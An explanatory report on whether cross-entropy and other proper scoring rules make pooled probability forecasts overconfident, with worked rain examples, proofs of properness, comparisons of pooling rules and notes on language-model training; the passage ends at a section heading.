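# Do Proper Scoring Rules Such as Cross-Entropy Make Aggregated Predictions Overconfident?

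## What the question asks

A probability forecast assigns a number to a possible event, such as a 70% chance of rain. Large language models make these forecasts constantly, assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. People grade probability forecasts with formulas called scoring rules, and they often combine several forecasts into one, hoping to make it more accurate. Cross-entropy, the formula developers use to train language models, is a proper scoring rule, which means it rewards forecasters for reporting exactly what they believe. Whether truthful forecasts become overconfident when combined is a separate question.

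Suppose three forecasters each put the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%. Averaging their probabilities gives 70%, and so does averaging their log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of rain to the chance of no rain). Multiplying their odds together gives 92.7%, if all three started from an even chance before they looked at any evidence. At 70%, three days in ten would stay dry, compared with about one in fourteen at 92.7%.

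The three reports are not enough to determine which answer is right. If all three forecasters studied the same satellite picture, the second and third opinions add nothing and 70% may well be correct, but three separate pieces of evidence could justify 92.7%. The answer also depends on how often it rains when each forecaster says 70%, and what chance each would have given before looking at any evidence.

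### Grading a forecast

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast based on the outcome. Conventions differ on whether higher or lower scores are better, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*; when the score is written as a loss, lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.3² = 0.09 on a wet day and 0.7² = 0.49 on a dry one. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same forecast scores 0.36 on a wet day and 1.20 on a dry one. Cross-entropy is the average log loss over many predictions. In training, a language model assigns probabilities to the candidates for the next word (strictly, the next fragment of text), and its loss depends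 on the probability it gave to the one that came next.

Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea of an honest score to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters minimize their expected loss, calculated from their own beliefs, only by reporting those beliefs. In a worked example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), someone who believes 70% expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 from reporting 70%. Reporting 90% raises the expected score to 0.25, which is worse. The log loss is also strictly proper.

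Some plausible-looking scoring rules are not proper. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a teaching note, gives the example of the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected loss of 0.42 if they announce 70%, but only 0.30 if they announce 100%. So a scoring rule can reward forecasters for exaggerating, but the Brier score and the log loss do not.

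### Calibrated, sharp, overconfident

A forecaster is calibrated when the forecast probabilities match how often the events happen. In the example from *Proper Scoring Rules*, it snows on 90% of the days that were given a 90% chance of snow. Even a forecaster who knows only the base rate (how often the event happens overall) can be calibrated. The table compares four forecasters over ten days, five of them wet.

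| Day | Rain? | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 50% | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| 2 | yes | 50% | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| 3 | yes | 50% | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| 4 | yes | 50% | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | no | 50% | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | no | 50% | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| 7 | no | 50% | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| 8 | no | 50% | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| 9 | no | 50% | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | yes | 50% | 20% | 5% | 40% |
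| Average Brier score | | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Average log loss | | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and forecaster A gives a 50% chance of rain every day. A is perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Forecaster B gives an 80% chance of rain on five days and a 20% chance on five others. It rains on four of the first five days and one of the other five, so B is also calibrated, but B distinguishes days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely.

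B differs from A in sharpness, the distance of the forecasts from the base rate, which is 30 percentage points for B and zero for A. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Forecast combinations*, their review of fifty years of work on the subject, that sharpness depends only on the forecasts and not on the outcomes. They describe the aim of probability forecasting as being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

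C has the same information as B but is overconfident, meaning that C's forecasts lie further from the base rate than the outcomes warrant. They are 45 points away, where 30 would be right. D also has the same information but is underconfident, with forecasts only 10 points from the base rate. Overconfidence in this sense is different from forecasting too much rain. C's forecasts are too high on the first five days and too low on the last five, and their average exactly matches the share of days with rain.

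Waghmare and Ziegel describe how to split the expected score into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for distinguishing between cases, plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with. For the Brier scores in the table, the last term is always 0.25. A has no penalty and no credit. B, C and D each have a credit of 0.09, but C also has a penalty of about 0.02 for overconfidence, and D has one of 0.04 for underconfidence. A good score therefore does not establish good calibration, since C scores better than the perfectly calibrated A on both measures.

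The Brier score ranks the timid forecaster D below the exaggerating forecaster C, while the log loss ranks C below D. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) describes a similar difference for bell-shaped forecasts of a quantity. The log loss gives a better score to a forecast with twice the true variance than to one with half of it, while a close relative of the Brier score gives a better score to the narrower forecast. So if cross-entropy penalises either error more heavily, it is overconfidence.

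The usual measure of overconfidence in forecasts is the calibration slope, the coefficient from regressing outcomes on forecasts. The target is 1. *Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics*, a 2019 paper on medical risk models, explains that a slope below 1 means the estimates are too extreme and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. Medical researchers commonly estimate the slope by logistic regression on the log-odds of the prediction, as in *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates*.

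For C, the forecasts have log-odds of plus and minus 2.94 and the observed frequencies have log-odds of plus and minus 1.39, so the slope is 1.39/2.94 = 0.47. D's slope is 3.4. A regression on the plain probabilities would give slopes of 0.67 for C and 3 for D, so a reported slope is hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

### Three ways to combine forecasts of one event

The three methods from the rain example are easier to tell apart when the forecasters disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) uses forecasts of 30% and 80%.

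The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights it gives (30% + 80%)/2 = 55%.

The logarithmic pool takes a weighted average of the log-odds, with weights that sum to 1, and converts it back into a probability. The two log-odds are −0.85 and 1.39, and their mean is 0.27, which corresponds to 57%.

Multiplying the odds means adding the log-odds without dividing by the number of forecasters. If the forecasters started from an even chance, multiplying odds of 3 to 7 by odds of 4 to 1 gives combined odds of 12 to 7, or 63%.

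That proviso matters more than it may seem to. The starting probability, or prior, is already inside every report, so multiplying three reports counts it three times and one has to divide it out twice. Go back to the three forecasts of 70%. Where it rains on 30% of days and the forecasters took that as their starting point, all three have seen strong signs of rain, and the combined answer is 98.6%. If the base rate is itself 70%, none of them has learned anything and the answer stays at 70%. And if it rains on 80% of days, each has seen something that speaks against rain, so three reports of 70% combine to only 44%. (All of this assumes separate evidence.)

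Both pools leave a unanimous opinion unchanged, a property that Wang and colleagues list for the linear pool. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, argue that this is a mistake in a rule for revising one's own beliefs. In one of their examples, two friends are unsure which country has Montevideo as its capital, and each is 60% confident that it is Uruguay. Averaging leaves them at 60%, as though the friend's agreement were no evidence, while multiplying their odds raises them to 69%.

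In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg defend the same rule, multiplying the odds. In their example, a reader thinks a claim is 40% likely and learns that a newspaper columnist thinks it is 80% likely. Averaging the two probabilities gives 60%, while multiplying the odds gives 73%. They argue that the order in which someone takes in two opinions should not affect their final probability, and that under some neutral assumptions this requirement strongly favours multiplication.

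Tammet and colleagues take a less partisan view, which is probably the most useful one here. They argue that each rule is exactly right in some situation, and that the numbers alone are not enough to tell which situation one is in. The linear pool is right when the reports describe alternative cases and nobody knows which case applies. Their example is a claim about "Cambridge" that has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the answer is 55%, and reasoning about evidence will not improve on it.

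Multiplying the odds is right when the reports are calibrated, start from the same prior and rest on evidence that is independent given the outcome. In the rain example, independence means that among wet days, knowing one forecaster's evidence doesn't help you predict another's, and likewise among dry days. The logarithmic pool with equal weights is right when the forecasters repeat the same evidence. It is also right when two forecasters have independent evidence and both report log-odds twice as large as their own evidence supports, because averaging halves the sum of their log-odds, which cancels the doubling.

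The same combined forecast can be overconfident or underconfident, depending on how often the event happens. If it rains on 70% of the days when all three forecasters say 70%, a combined forecast of 92.7% is overconfident. If it rains on 92.7% of those days, the 70% that either pool gives is underconfident, even though every forecaster may be perfectly calibrated.

### The other meaning of "aggregated"

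Everything above concerns several forecasts of one event. "Aggregating" can also mean building a single prediction from forecasts of different events, such as the number of projects in a portfolio that will succeed or the chance that at least one of two safeguards holds. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review, setting aside methods that make forecasts for the parts of a hierarchy add up to the forecast for the whole.

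Joint predictions raise a different problem, because they can be overconfident even when no single forecast is at fault. Take two attempts at a programming task with success probabilities of 30% and 80%, an example from Tammet and colleagues. The chance that at least one attempt works is 86% if failures are independent. It is only 80% if the stronger attempt solves everything that the weaker one solves, and it could in principle reach 100% if the two tend to fail on different tasks. Both forecasts can be truthful and calibrated in all of these cases. They don't include how the outcomes are correlated, so whoever computes the joint probability has to get that information elsewhere.

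### Where the views part

There are four views on whether truthful forecasts become overconfident in combination, and they are less opposed than they first appear.

One view is that a strictly proper score does not reward overconfidence and so cannot cause it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* even recommends training on such scores with no separate calibration step. A second view is that averages of truthful forecasts tend to be underconfident, because each forecaster lacks some of what the others know and averaging does not add up their separate knowledge. A third is that combining forecasts causes overconfidence when the rule treats every forecast as fresh evidence, because it then counts shared evidence several times. The last is that trained models are already overconfident before anyone pools their predictions.

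The first and last of these can both be true, because properness is defined by expected loss and a real training run is finite. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper rules as rewards for a language model and finds that they produce different reward patterns during training, although each rewards truthful reports in expectation. It covers one base model and one dataset, so it is better evidence that theory and training differ than of how much they usually differ.

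In any particular case, the views differ over whether the individual forecasts are calibrated, how much evidence they share, and which rule combines them. Calibration and shared evidence are facts about the forecasters that someone has to measure, while the rule is a choice that is still open for language models.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, averages ten forecasts per question. In its tests, the Brier score fell sharply as the number of forecasts rose from one to five, and a little more up to fifteen. Taking the median, or dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, did about as well. As the table shows, a forecaster can score well and still be overconfident or underconfident, so a falling Brier score does not show that the average is calibrated. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) measures calibration error as well as the Brier score,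 and compares the plain average of two models' forecasts with the logarithmic pool and several other rules.

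## Why cross-entropy rewards truthful probabilities

The log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, and a few lines of algebra show exactly how much any false report worsens a forecaster's expected score. So if truthful forecasts are overconfident when combined, the cause must be the forecasters' beliefs or the method of combination, not a reward for exaggeration.

### The cost of misreporting

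Let p be the probability that a forecaster believes, q the probability that the forecaster reports, and L(q, p) the expected loss of reporting q when the event has probability p. Waghmare and Ziegel call a scoring rule proper if L(p, p) ≤ L(q, p) for every p and q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p. A rule that assigns a loss of 1 to every report is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives forecasters no reason to be truthful.

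Under the log loss, reporting q has an expected loss of −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). A truthful forecaster sets q = p and expects −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is the entropy of the event, a measure of how uncertain it is. Subtracting the entropy leaves the excess loss:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Applying this inequality with x = q/p and x = (1 − q)/(1 − p) shows that the negative of the divergence is at most (q − p) + (p − q) = 0. Equality requires q = p, so the log loss is strictly proper. The same argument works for any number of outcomes, including the many thousands of text fragments in a language model's vocabulary.

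For the Brier score, the expected loss is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), and the squared error (q − p)² is zero only when the report is truthful (q = p).

If an event has a true probability of 80%, a forecaster who reports 80% has an expected log loss of 0.500 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Reporting 90% adds 0.044 nats to that loss, while reporting 70% adds 0.026. Either error adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score. The table also includes a larger error in each direction and another strictly proper rule, the spherical score. This is the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, with a minus sign to make it a loss.

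| Report (truth: 80%) | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score | Excess spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 0.083 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| 70% | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 99% | 0.429 | 0.036 | 0.023 |

Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that this pattern holds for yes/no events in general. If an event is more likely than not and two reports miss its probability by the same amount, the more cautious report does better under the log loss, the more extreme one does better under the spherical score, and the two tie under the Brier score. Under the log loss, a larger error can even increase the expected loss less than a smaller one. If the true probability is 80%, a report of 89% raises the expected loss by 0.034 nats, which is more than a report of 70% does.

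However, the log loss penalizes reports close to 0 or 1 most heavily, and these are not always the overconfident ones. Suppose an event with a base rate of 5% has a 20% chance on one occasion. By symmetry with the table, reporting 10% raises the expected loss by 0.044 nats, and reporting 30% raises it by 0.026. The report of 10% is underconfident because it lies closer to the base rate, but it has the larger penalty. Most words are also rare events, so we cannot assume that cross-entropy always penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence in a language model.

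### One curve for every proper rule

The log loss and the Brier score belong to a large family, and a single theorem describes all of it. Leonard Savage published a version for finitely many outcomes in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery gave the general version in 2007. As Waghmare and Ziegel state it, a scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if one can build it from a strictly concave function, which is the rule's entropy. (The theorem assumes, among other things, that truthful reports have a finite expected loss.)

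For a yes/no event, one can draw the construction by plotting the entropy as an arch over the interval from 0 to 1 and adding the tangent at the reported probability. The tangent's height at 1 is the loss if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the loss if it does not. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) has the same picture upside down, because its scores are rewards. For the Brier score, the arch is p(1 − p). At a report of 70%, the arch has height 0.21 and slope −0.4, so the tangent's height is 0.09 at 1 and 0.49 at 0. These are the Brier scores for a 70% forecast of rain on a wet day and a dry day.

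The drawing also shows why reporting one's true belief minimizes expected loss. If someone believes p and reports q, their expected loss is the height at p of the tangent drawn at q. Each tangent lies above the arch except where it touches it, so the lowest tangent at p is the one drawn at p. Any other report adds an expected loss equal to the gap at p between its tangent and the arch.

The log loss becomes infinite when an event occurs that the forecaster gave a probability of zero. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) therefore states the theorem once for rules with finite values and once for rules that allow infinite ones.

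*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives an equivalent description, in which every proper rule is a weighted mixture of elementary scores, one for each threshold between 0 and 1. One can think of each threshold as a decision, such as cancelling a picnic if the chance of rain exceeds 60%. A false report leads to the wrong decision at every threshold between the belief and the report, which worsens the expected score. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log loss weights a threshold θ by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4.8 at 70% and 11.1 at 90%. This helps explain why it penalizes errors of the same size more heavily near 0 and 1.

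The theorem leaves a lot of freedom in designing a rule. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) shows that almost any reward that never falls as the forecast rises can be used when the event happens, as long as the designer chooses a matching reward for when it does not. For example, the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewarded exaggeration in an earlier example, gives a penalty of 1 − q if the event happens and q if it does not. Replacing only the second penalty with −q − ln(1 − q) makes the rule strictly proper.

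### Calibration and sharpness

Over many events, the excess loss acts as a penalty for miscalibration, like the one in the Brier scores of the rain table. If an event happens on a fraction f of the occasions when a forecaster gives it probability q, the average loss on those occasions is the entropy at f plus the divergence between f and q. Averaged over all forecasts, the divergence is the miscalibration penalty, and the credit for distinguishing between cases is the entropy at the base rate minus the average entropy at f.

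For the ten days in that table, the entropy at the base rate is 0.693 nats. B, C and D all separate the days into the same two groups, which lowers the entropy to 0.500. B has no penalty, C has one of 0.140 and D has one of 0.092. Adding these to 0.500 gives the log losses of 0.50, 0.64 and 0.59 in the table.

Among calibrated forecasters, sharper ones score better under cross-entropy, since a calibrated forecaster's average loss is the average entropy of their own forecasts. This does not encourage too much sharpness, because pushing the same forecasts further from the base rate, as C does, leaves the credit unchanged and adds a penalty.

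Waghmare and Ziegel also give the result in a form that suits machine learning, where a model sees some input before each prediction. The expected loss is lowest only if the model reports the true probability of the outcome given the input, for practically every input. Such a model is therefore calibrated. This result applies to the whole population of cases, though, and an overconfident model can have the lowest loss on a finite training set.

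### Forecasters who doubt their own distribution

*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* argues that it can be worth adjusting a forecast in case the belief behind it is wrong. This challenges the usual claim that proper rules leave no room for hedging. The paper considers a forecaster who knows the past distribution of some quantity exactly but suspects that its spread will change, and thinks a rise and a fall by the same factor are equally likely. In many such cases, reporting the past distribution is not the best choice. For bell curves and several other common shapes, a wider forecast has a lower expected log loss.

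Suppose the standard deviation used to be 1 and will now be either 2 or ½, with equal chances. Among bell curves with the right centre, the one with a variance of 2.125 has the lowest expected log loss, 0.19 nats below that of the past distribution. This variance is the average of the two possible variances, 4 and 0.25, so it is the variance the forecaster ought to expect. The wider forecast is a more honest report of the forecaster's uncertainty, and calling it a hedge seems misleading. The paper notes that a full mixture of the possible distributions would have the lowest expected loss, but its forecaster doesn't know enough to construct that mixture and looks for a better forecast within the original family.

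For a single yes/no event, being unsure of the probability is no reason to report a more cautious one. Someone who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 70% or 90% believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the expected log loss of any report depends only on that 80%. Reporting 75% instead, in the hope of avoiding the heavier penalty for overconfidence, raises the expected loss by 0.007 nats.

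The argument is stronger when the forecaster or model cannot express the true probabilities. The scoring rule then determines which wrong forecast is best, and different proper rules make different errors optimal. For exponential distributions, which often describe waiting times, the best hedge is a forecast sharper than the past data support under a quadratic rule like Brier's, but a flatter one under the continuous ranked probability score, a common rule for forecasts of a quantity.

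The paper finds a related pattern in rankings of ten leading forecasters from a hub that collected predictions of Covid-19 deaths in the United States. The four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on average under the log loss than under the continuous ranked probability score, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places lower. Choosing forecasters by a proper score can therefore favour one kind of error, but for the log loss that error is usually excessive width, with exceptions for some skewed distributions.

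### From the next token to whole texts

A language model outputs the probability of the next token (a word or a fragment of one) given the tokens before it. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains why training on these probabilities is enough to learn the probabilities of whole texts. By the chain rule, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If a model gives one token 50% and the next 20%, it gives the pair 10%, and the token losses of 0.69 and 1.61 add up to 2.30, the log loss for the pair. So minimizing next-token cross-entropy also minimizes the log loss for whole texts, and a model reaches the minimum when it gives every text its true probability of appearing.

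The log loss is especially convenient for this because it depends only on the probability of the text that appeared. Shao and colleagues cite a proof that, apart from rescaling, no other proper rule has this property. Computing the Brier score of a whole text would require the probability of every possible text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens.

They avoid the problem by applying the Brier and spherical scores to each token separately. The total is no longer the Brier score of the whole text, but it still has its minimum at the true distribution, because the correct probabilities for every next token determine the correct probability of every text. They reported better text generation after fine-tuning the open models LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B with these scores, but better generation does not imply better calibration.

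The loss is averaged over contexts as they occur in the training text. A context that never occurs there contributes nothing to the loss, so properness guarantees nothing about the model's predictions in it.

Even in familiar contexts, the target is the distribution of text in the corpus, not the probability that a claim is true. Suppose that 30% of the passages beginning "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney". A model with the lowest possible cross-entropy would then give "Sydney" a probability of 30%. That would be a perfectly calibrated prediction of what people write, even though Sydney is not the capital. Similarly, a model that gives rain a probability of 100% still has to divide that probability between "rain", "showers" and "wet weather". The probability of the text matches the probability of the claim when the text records outcomes accurately and in fixed wording, as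 a weather log does.

Developers sometimes change the target on purpose to avoid overconfident predictions. In label smoothing, they replace the observed token with a mixture of that token and an even spread over the vocabulary. Shao and colleagues show that the loss remains strictly proper, but for the smoothed distribution. With 100 options and 10% smoothing, the best report for an outcome that is certain to occur is 90.1%. A model trained this way can be underconfident about the text while reporting exactly the probabilities its loss rewards.

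### Honest but wrong

A proper scoring rule removes an incentive to misreport beliefs, but it cannot make them accurate. Suppose forecaster C believes the 95% and 5% in the rain table. C expects a log loss of 0.20 and gets 0.64. Reporting 80% and 20% would have scored better, but C would have expected it to score worse. C has to learn from the outcomes, and the scoring rule helps only by showing how large the loss was.

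The guarantee also applies only to the forecast being scored. Suppose three forecasters each report a 70% chance of rain, and an editor multiplies their odds and announces 92.7%. On days when 70% would be right, the announcement has an excess log loss of 0.23 nats, but the forecasters' scores don't change, because they depend only on their own reports and the weather. Discouraging the editor's error would require scoring the combined forecast. The properness of cross-entropy therefore can't settle whether aggregated predictions are overconfident.

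The guarantee concerns expected loss, so an exaggerated forecast can score better by luck for some time. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who reports 90% scores better than one who reports 80% whenever the event happens. Over ten independent events of this kind, the forecaster who reports 90% has the lower total log loss 38% of the time. Over a hundred events, that falls to 8%.

### Prizes and risk aversion

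Luck matters more when only the top forecaster wins a prize. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) credit Lichtendahl and Winkler with showing in 2007 that forecasters who want to maximize their chance of winning exaggerate their reports. Monroe and colleagues give the example of a contest over one event, scored by the Brier score, which is strictly proper. One forecaster knows that the event has a 20% chance, while a rival knows nothing and believes 50%. If both are truthful, the rival wins only when the event happens, which is 20% of the time. In equilibrium, both report certainties they don't believe. The informed forecaster reports 0%, while the rival picks 0% or 100% at random and wins 35% of the time.

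Monroe and colleagues find, though, that over many events the best forecaster may gain by reporting less extreme probabilities. For example, one forecaster might correctly believe that a particular outcome has a 90% chance in each of 32 events, while everyone else reports 50%. If the forecaster reports 90%, they win as long as fewer than 30% of the events turn out the other way. If they report 70%, halfway to everyone else's number, they win as long as fewer than 40% do. Reporting 70% worsens their expected score but makes them more likely to win.

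This disproves the folklore that honesty is always best in a long contest, although the difference in this example is tiny. The truthful forecaster would lose about one contest in 1,200, and the moderate one about one in 180,000. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be roughly truthful if they are unsure enough about each other's ability and about the outcomes.

Together with the 2007 result, this means the direction of the distortion depends on the forecaster's position in the contest. Someone who is behind needs a more variable score to have a chance of winning, while someone far ahead wants a less variable one. A pool of contest forecasts could therefore contain exaggerated reports from weak forecasters and overly cautious ones from the strongest.

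Forecasting platforms have had similar problems. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argued that Metaculus tournaments encouraged people to distort their probabilities to win one of the few prizes, and proved that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule was not proper. Even the ordinary Brier score creates bad incentives when forecasters choose their own questions and want a low average score. Someone whose average is 0.16 should avoid every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly.

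In another of their examples, a platform compares each person's Brier score with the average score of the others. A forecaster who knows nothing can then do well by copying the crowd's average forecast, because that forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual scores. Copied forecasts add no evidence to the pool, however many there are.

Risk aversion can distort reports even when forecasters aren't competing. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) considers forecasters who are paid according to a proper rule but value each additional dollar less than the one before. On yes/no questions, these forecasters report probabilities closer to 50% than the ones they believe. For payments based on the log loss and a standard utility function with constant risk aversion α, the log-odds of the best report are the believed log-odds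 divided by 1 + αb, where b is the size of the stakes. If αb = 1, a forecaster who believes 80% reports 67%, and one who believes 90% reports 75%. If the stakes are a tenth as large, the forecaster who believes 80% reports 78%.

Anyone who pools such reports could mistake this caution for real doubt. The reports are underconfident when the base rate is near 50%. For rare events they are too high. At the larger stakes, for example, someone who believes the probability is 10% reports 25%.

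Ordinary language-model training reduces the average cross-entropy itself, with no prize or payment, so contest incentives and risk aversion give no reason to expect distorted probabilities. Picking the top model from a leaderboard is more like a contest, and if the test set is small, the top model may have won by luck with exaggerated probabilities.

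## The view that averages of truthful forecasts are too cautious

Cross-entropy rewards truthful reports, and truthful forecasters who know how strong their evidence is are calibrated. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, call the assumption of calibration under a proper score "to some degree, self-fulfilling". But the average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident, the opposite of the problem this report asks about.

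Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that, for yes/no events, any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough (too cautious). Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, credits Hora with noting the same in 2004 for forecasts of a continuous quantity.

Forecaster B in the rain table is calibrated and gives an 80% chance of rain on half of all days and 20% on the other half. Suppose a second forecaster is just as good and has evidence that is independent of B's given the outcome.

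| Reports | Share of days | Average | How often it rains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| One 80%, one 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

When the two forecasters agree, their average is 30 points from the base rate, but it should be 44 points away. The average's calibration slope is therefore 44/30, or 1.47 on the probability scale, although each forecaster has a slope of 1.

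### The proof

Let Y be the outcome (1 or 0), X₁ to Xₖ the forecasts, and A their average with fixed positive weights wᵢ that sum to 1.

The first step is that the covariance of Y with a calibrated forecast equals the variance of that forecast. Given the report, the expected outcome is the report itself, and whatever remains of Y is unrelated to it. The covariance of Y with the average is then the weighted mean of the forecasts' variances. Dividing by the variance of the average gives the slope from regressing the outcome on it:

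slope = Σ wᵢ Var(Xᵢ) / Var(A)

In the example, each forecast has a variance of 0.09 and the average has a variance of 0.0612, which again gives 1.47.

It remains to show that the numerator is larger than the denominator. Expanding the variance of the average gives

Var(A) = Σ wᵢ Var(Xᵢ) − Σ wᵢwⱼ Var(Xᵢ − Xⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of forecasters. So the slope exceeds 1 unless the difference between every two forecasts is constant. Calibrated forecasts all have the same mean, the base rate, so a constant difference has to be zero, and the forecasts are identical. In every other case the slope is above 1. A calibrated average would have a slope of 1, so the average is uncalibrated, and it errs towards caution.

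Krüger measures the same effect by comparing a forecast's actual loss with the loss expected if the forecast were right. In the example, the averaged forecasts imply an expected Brier score of 0.189, but the actual score is 0.131. Krüger proves that this gap is always twice the average disagreement, which is 0.029 here. For two equally weighted forecasts, the average disagreement is a quarter of the squared difference between them. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) likewise describes an average that becomes more underconfident as the crowd becomes more diverse.

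For quantities such as tomorrow's temperature, excess caution means a distribution that is too wide. Suppose two calibrated forecasters issue bell curves centred on 19 and 21 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 2, and usually differ by this much. The linear pool has a variance of 5, because the gap between the centres adds 1 to each forecaster's variance of 4. But averaging cancels some of their errors, so the pooled centre of 20 has an expected squared error of only 3. Averaging the curves' quantiles instead of their probabilities gives a bell curve with a variance of 4, which is better but still too wide. Krüger proves that, under mild conditions, quantile averages of calibrated forecasts are uncalibrated too.

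### The evidence that averaging leaves out

Two experts who share a prior of 1/2 might both report 2/3. In an example from Satopää and colleagues, someone draws a coin at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, flips it, and gets heads. Heads is twice as likely from the two-headed coin, so anyone who sees the flip should think there is a 2/3 chance that the coin has two heads. If both experts saw the same flip, the combined answer is still 2/3. But if each saw a separate flip of the coin land heads, the odds that it has two heads double twice, from 1:1 to 4:1, and the combined answer is 4/5.

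The average is 2/3 in both cases. When the experts always see the same flip, their reports are always identical, which is the theorem's one exception. With separate flips, they sometimes disagree. If one sees heads and the other tails, the coin must be fair, so the right answer is 0. The average of 2/3 and 0 is 1/3, which is again too close to the base rate of 1/2.

Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, explain the problem in terms of variance. A calibrated forecast that uses more information varies more from case to case. The best combination of several calibrated reports therefore varies at least as much as the most variable of them. An average never varies more than the most variable report, and usually varies less. In the rain example, the variance is 0.132 for the best combined forecast, 0.09 for each forecaster's report and 0.061 for the average.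 Satopää and Ungar argue that the median has the same weakness, because it also reduces variance. The problem does not depend on the forecasters being people, and *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* notes that its own analysis applies equally to statistical models.

How far the average should move depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Satopää and colleagues model this with a pool of tiny pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against. The event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of one part of the pool and reports the correct probability given that sum. If the pool is Gaussian with total variance 1, a forecaster who sees a share δ of it, with sum x, reports Φ(x/√(1 − δ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

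Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the pool of information and both report 70%. If they saw the same part, the correct combined forecast is 70%. It rises to 77% if half of what each saw was common to both, and to 92% if there was no overlap.

The last figure is higher than the 84% that multiplying the odds would give. In this model, separate parts of the pool are independent, but they become dependent once the outcome is known. If the total is positive and one part is weak, the rest was probably strong. Two parts that point the same way are therefore more informative than they would be if they were independent given the outcome. So even multiplying the odds can be too cautious, although people usually suspect that rule of overconfidence.

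The theorem describes the average over many cases, and in a particular case the averaged forecast can still be too extreme. Another example from Satopää and colleagues has four equally likely situations. One forecaster can tell situations 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, and the other can tell 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. Their example uses algebra, and the table gives numbers for two possible worlds.

| Situation | First report | Second report | Average | True chance, world one | True chance, world two |
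|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 0% |

Both forecasters are calibrated in both worlds, their reports are equally frequent, and the average has a slope of 2. But when both say 60%, the event happens 90% of the time in world one and only 40% of the time in world two. Moving the average further from 50% lowers the overall expected Brier score in either world, but in world two it makes the forecast for situation 1 worse. This pattern may be rare in practice, but it means a slope above 1 doesn't justify extremizing every forecast.

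### Two reasons for extremizing

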